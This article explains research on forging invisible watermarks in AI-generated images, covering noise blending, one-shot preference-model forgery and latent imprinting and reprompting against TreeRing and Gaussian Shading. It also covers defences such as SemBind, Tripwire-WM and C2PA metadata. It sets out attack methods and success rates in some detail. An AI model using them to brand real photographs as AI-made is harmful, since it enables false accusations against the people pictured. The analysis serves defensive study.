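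It also gives a malicious person an easier option than either of the paper's attacks. They could upload someone else's real photograph to an AI editor, ask for a minor change, and circulate the result with a genuine watermark. Google notes that very small edits may not leave a detectable mark, so the change would have to be large enough to leave one. Better protection against forgery wouldn't stop this, because the watermark owner's software would have applied the mark.

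## What happened to forgery after the paper, and can it be prevented?

News coverage of the paper in October 2023 was mostly about removing watermarks. *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, a Wired report republished by TRAILS, a University of Maryland AI institute, opens with Feizi's claim that "We broke all of them" and gives forgery one sentence. The experts in the article also responded mainly to removal. Tom Goldstein, one of TreeRing's designers, said, "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things." That is a fair defence of a detector that misses some fakes, but it doesn't address the problem of real photographs being flagged.

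Some reports also confused the paper's categories. Wired described high-perturbation watermarks as visible, although TreeRing's watermarks are in that group and people cannot see them. Inquirer Technology's *Study says watermarking AI images doesn’t work* (2023) inserts "[high-perturbation]" into a quotation of the paper's description of noise blending, which implies that the attack was only for those watermarks, but Saberi and colleagues had tested it on both low- and high-perturbation ones. The article also repeats Feizi's prediction to The Register that Google's approach "is not going to work", and the team's admission that they hadn't analysed Google's or OpenAI's watermarks.

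### Forging from one marked image

Noise blending damages the photograph, and the attacker has to get the watermark's owner to mark an image of noise. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, argue that such an image is hard to obtain by prompting and that a service could easily block the request. If the watermark records which user requested an image, the forgery also identifies the attacker. They add that Saberi's code gets its TreeRing noise images without prompting, by having the service sample the noise pixels and build the rings into them. An ordinary user couldn't arrange this.

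Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, showed how to forge a watermark without the owner's tool. Their attack uses one marked image and never queries the detector. It applies to watermarks added to a finished picture, and treats the watermark as an unnatural texture that a neural network can learn to separate from the picture underneath.

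To train the network, they took ordinary photographs and added artificial waves, lines or noise to them. The network *R* gives each image a score, and training pushes the score of the clean version above that of the spoiled one. No real watermarks are involved. The attacker then looks for the pattern δ whose subtraction from the marked image $x_w$ raises the score most:

$$\hat w = \arg\max_\delta R(x_w - \delta).$$

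The result, $\hat w$, is an estimate of the watermark, which the attacker adds to another picture.

Training on real watermarks instead of artificial patterns made the attack less effective. On a scheme called MBRS, the forged bits matched the original message 67% of the time, compared with 83% with artificial patterns. Souček and colleagues think the network had overfitted to real watermarks, which are less varied.

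They compared their attack with older ones on four schemes. The scheme columns below give the average share of message bits the decoder read correctly from forged images, where guessing would give 0.5. PSNR measures how closely the forged image matches the original, and higher is better.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
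| Noise blending | the watermarking tool | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 21.8 |
| Grey-image blending | the watermarking tool | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 52.9 |
| Averaging | 100 marked images | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 26.2 |
| Warfare | 1,000 marked images | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 39.6 |
| Preference model | one marked image | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 31.3 |

A PSNR of 21.8 means a typical change of about 21 brightness steps out of 255, and 31.3 means about 7. The preference model therefore changes the image about a third as much, and it also transfers the watermark better. Part of the gap comes from the settings, because the noise-blending test used α = 0.1, which leaves only a tenth of the watermark's strength.

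The grey-image row shows that even an attacker with the tool didn't need Saberi's noise. A mark extracted from a plain grey picture transferred better on all four schemes and changed the photograph by less than one step per pixel.

Souček and colleagues don't report how many forgeries a detector would accept. MBRS hides 256 bits, and Jiang and colleagues put the detection threshold for that length at about 0.613. The preference model's average of 0.83 is far above that threshold, while noise blending's average of 0.61 is almost equal to it.

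TrustMark resisted every attack fairly well. Its encoder adapts the mark to the picture, and its decoder also takes the picture into account. Video Seal's encoder adapts the mark too, but its decoder mostly ignores the picture and accepts a mark made for a different picture. If RivaGAN resisted noise blending because it adapts its pattern, that adaptation alone may not protect it from newer attacks.

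### Copying the starting noise

The preference model cannot forge TreeRing, whose mark affects where objects appear in the picture rather than its fine texture. Müller and colleagues attack this kind of watermark by copying the initial latent of a marked image. In their illustration, they transfer the mark from a generated picture of a diving cat to a photograph of the moon landing.

The attacker needs one marked image and any diffusion model of their own. They run this model backwards on the marked image to estimate its starting noise, $n_w$. For the attack on real photographs, called imprinting, they then convert the photograph into the model's compressed representation, *z*, and search for a change δ that makes the photograph lead back to the same noise:

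$$\min_\delta \lVert I(z+\delta) - n_w \rVert_2,$$

where *I* is the backward run. Converting *z* + δ back into pixels gives a picture that resembles the original photograph but carries the cat's watermark.

A second attack, reprompting, uses the stolen noise to generate a new picture with a different prompt. It can make a service seem responsible for an obscene image that its model never produced, but it doesn't work on real photographs.

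Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the attacker's model and tried to forge marks from four others. Besides TreeRing, they tested Gaussian Shading, which encodes a message in the starting noise and can identify the user who requested an image. These are the shares of forgeries that the detector accepted, after 150 rounds of optimisation for imprinting and with a single attempt for reprompting:

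| Model that made the marked image | Gaussian Shading, imprinting | Gaussian Shading, reprompting | TreeRing, imprinting | TreeRing, reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anime version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 89.6% |
| SDXL | 100% | 99.5% | 99% | 96.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 93.4% | 84% | 87.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 65.6% | 23% | 12.8% |

The Gaussian Shading threshold allowed one false positive in a million, so these results are strong. Whenever the detector accepted a forgery, it also attributed it to the intended victim out of 100,000 users. The TreeRing threshold was much looser, allowing 1% false positives. But when *SemBind* tested imprinting against TreeRing at one in a million, at least 99% of forgeries still passed. In that test, the attacker's model and the target model both came from the Stable Diffusion family.

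With several tries per marked image, the success rate of reprompting rose to 88% on FLUX.1 with Gaussian Shading and 35% with TreeRing. These figures count a success if any try passes, so an attacker without a detector wouldn't know which one to use.

The attack works across models because separately trained models compress images in similar ways. It succeeded more often when the two models compressed images more similarly, which may be why FLUX.1 was hardest to attack.

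*WAVES* had failed to add TreeRing marks because its changes to the noise were too imprecise. Imprinting avoids this by aiming for the noise of a picture that already has the right values.

After 150 rounds, the forged photographs have a PSNR, a measure of how closely they match the originals, of only about 20. This is no better than with noise blending, though Müller and colleagues attribute it to shifted edges rather than grain. They consider the photographs' scores on a measure closer to human perception acceptable up to 100 rounds. Faces and text distort easily, but an attacker can exclude those areas from the changes.

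Raising the detection threshold doesn't help much. Müller and colleagues compared forgeries with genuine marked images after ordinary processing such as JPEG compression and added noise. The scores overlapped, so a threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject many genuine marked images.

### Claims about marks in use

Most of these results concern schemes whose code is public. In *WMCopier*, Dong and Shuai (2025) report that their forgeries also worked against Amazon's closed watermarking system. They train a diffusion model on marked images, then use it to add the same mark to other images. According to Souček and colleagues, such methods need thousands of images with the same hidden message, which may be hard to find if the message changes with the user or the date.

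In April 2026 a software developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID well enough to strip its mark from images and insert it into others. Weatherbed (2026) reported in The Verge article *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that Google rejected the claim. A Google spokesperson said it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks."

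That statement covers removal but not insertion. About removal, Aloshdenny claimed only that he could confuse the decoder, not that he could delete the mark. Weatherbed, who hadn't tried the tool, judged that SynthID did not appear to have been cracked to the point where unskilled people could add or remove its marks. Her article gives no count of ordinary photographs that Google's detector flagged after Aloshdenny's treatment, so readers can't tell from it whether he could forge the mark.

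### Tying the mark to the picture

Imprinting, reprompting and the preference model all transfer a genuine watermark to an image it wasn't made for. A detector could reject these forgeries if the watermark depended on the image's content.

SemBind does this for watermarks in the starting noise, using a private neural network that turns an image into a string of bits. Pictures from the same prompt get nearly the same string, while pictures from different prompts get strings that differ in about half their bits. The service first generates a throwaway picture from the user's prompt and computes its string. It uses the string to choose which values in the marked starting noise should change sign, then generates the user's picture from the altered noise. The detector computes the string of the picture under test and uses it to reverse the sign changes.

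If the picture shows something else, the detector reverses the wrong signs. Suppose the string controls a share σ of the noise values. Two unrelated strings differ about half the time, so roughly σ/2 of the signs come out wrong. At σ = 1, half the signs are wrong, which is no better than random noise. At σ = 0.5, only a quarter are wrong, and a scheme with good error correction may still recover the mark.

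The results fit this arithmetic. With σ = 1, the success rate of imprinting against TreeRing and Gaussian Shading fell from nearly 100% to at most 10%. With σ = 0.5, up to 27% of forgeries still passed on the PRC scheme and up to 59% on Gaussian Shading++. A larger σ would stop more forgeries but make genuine watermarks more fragile. Even at 0.5, the detector recognised 86% of blurred PRC images in one test, down from 100%.

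Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Reject and Report*, that when SemBind rejects a forgery, the picture looks like any unmarked image, so the watermark's owner never learns of the attack. Their system, Tripwire-WM, published in November 2026, can both reject a forgery and report the attempt.

Every value in the starting noise has a sign and a size. PRC and Gaussian Shading++ put their marks in the signs and leave the sizes random. Tripwire-WM uses the sizes to store a 128-bit summary of the picture's content. A forger who copies the noise copies both, so the moon landing image would carry a summary of the diving cat picture rather than its own.

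The service generates a draft picture, summarises it, and encodes the summary as a longer string with enough redundancy to survive errors. It scrambles this string with a secret random one and writes one bit into each noise value. For a 0 it keeps the original size, *a*. For a 1 it replaces it with

$$\mathrm{Flip}(a) = F^{-1}(1-F(a)),$$

where *F*(*a*) is the share of random sizes smaller than *a*. A size at the 10th percentile, about 0.13, becomes the one at the 90th, about 1.64. Small and large sizes trade places, but the overall distribution stays the same. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell the marked pictures from unmarked ones, provided the underlying scheme also has this property. The main cost is time, because generating a draft raises the total from 3 seconds to 6.

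The detector gives one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the detector finds | Accepts the picture? | Alerts the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | a mark and a matching summary | yes | no |
| Forged | a mark, but a mismatched summary or signs that someone replaced the sizes | no | yes |
| Unverified | a mark, but a summary too damaged to read | no | no |
| Unwatermarked | no mark | no | no |

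"Unverified" is mainly for genuine pictures after heavy processing. In a forgery, the mark also identifies the generated picture it came from, so the owner can start an investigation there. That picture may belong to an innocent user whose work the forger copied.

### How well Tripwire-WM works

Wang and colleagues let the forger use the owner's own diffusion model, the hardest case for the defence. They tested plain captions of photographs from a collection called MS-COCO, and a set of prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. The ranges cover PRC and Gaussian Shading++:

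| Attack | Prompts | SemBind accepts | Tripwire-WM accepts | Tripwire-WM reports as forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprinting | photo captions | 17.0–55.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imprinting | Stable Diffusion prompts | 9.0–43.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reprompting | photo captions | 16.9–46.2% | 1.4–1.8% | 93.9–94.3% |
| Reprompting | Stable Diffusion prompts | 38.2–61.4% | 11.3–13.4% | 78.3–81.9% |

Tripwire-WM also accepted at least 99% of genuine marked pictures and wrongly reported at most 1% as forged. This is a large improvement, though the best-known reprompting figure, 1.8%, applies only to photo captions. Because imprinting is slow, each 0% success rate comes from only 100 forgeries, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

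Other ways of spotting forgeries did much worse. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* derives a minimum distortion that a forger without the owner's model cannot avoid, and proposes two tests to detect it. In Wang's experiments, one test flagged more than 95% of blurred genuine pictures as forgeries. The other gave few false alarms but caught at most 28.6% of reprompting forgeries made with the owner's model.

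Tripwire-WM's weakest point is probably its coarse summary of a picture, which distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another. On the Stable Diffusion prompts, about 4% of reprompting forgeries passed when the old and new prompts were least alike, and about a quarter passed when they were most alike.

This matters for false accusations because forgers can often choose which marked picture to copy the watermark from. Someone who wants to discredit a photograph of a politician in a hospital bed could start with an AI-generated picture of a similar scene. The imprinting tests paired marked pictures with unrelated photographs, so their perfect result doesn't cover this case.

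The network that summarises pictures also has to stay secret. It builds on three image-recognition models, and a forger who guessed one of them got at most 9.2% of reprompting forgeries accepted. A forger who attacked all three together reached 60.2%, and one who had the network itself reached 82.6%. An extra check, which compares the summary before and after a light diffusion purification, cut the last two rates to zero. Wang and colleagues warn that a forger who knew about the check could adapt to it.

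A public detector, like the one Google now runs for SynthID, would create a similar risk. The tests cover only forgers who cannot query the detector, and Wang and colleagues write that a public service would need to limit queries.

SynthID couldn't simply adopt Tripwire-WM, which needs a watermark in the starting noise. Souček and colleagues list SynthID among watermarks added after generation. For these, they recommend training the decoder to reject a watermark taken from another picture. TrustMark's results suggest that this can work, at least against the attacks they tried.

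### Signed metadata

Signed metadata protects against forgery in a different way. C2PA, the standard behind the Content Credentials in Berg's file, ties the signed record to the image data, so the check fails if a forger copies the record to another picture. But the record is easy to lose. Wang and colleagues note that re-encoding the file removes it, whereas a watermark can survive a screenshot.

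Since May 2026, OpenAI has put both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark in its images, according to TNW. This helps people trace genuine AI images, because the watermark may remain after the metadata is gone. It is less useful against forgery, because a real photograph with a forged watermark and a screenshot of a genuine OpenAI image would both have a watermark but no metadata from OpenAI.
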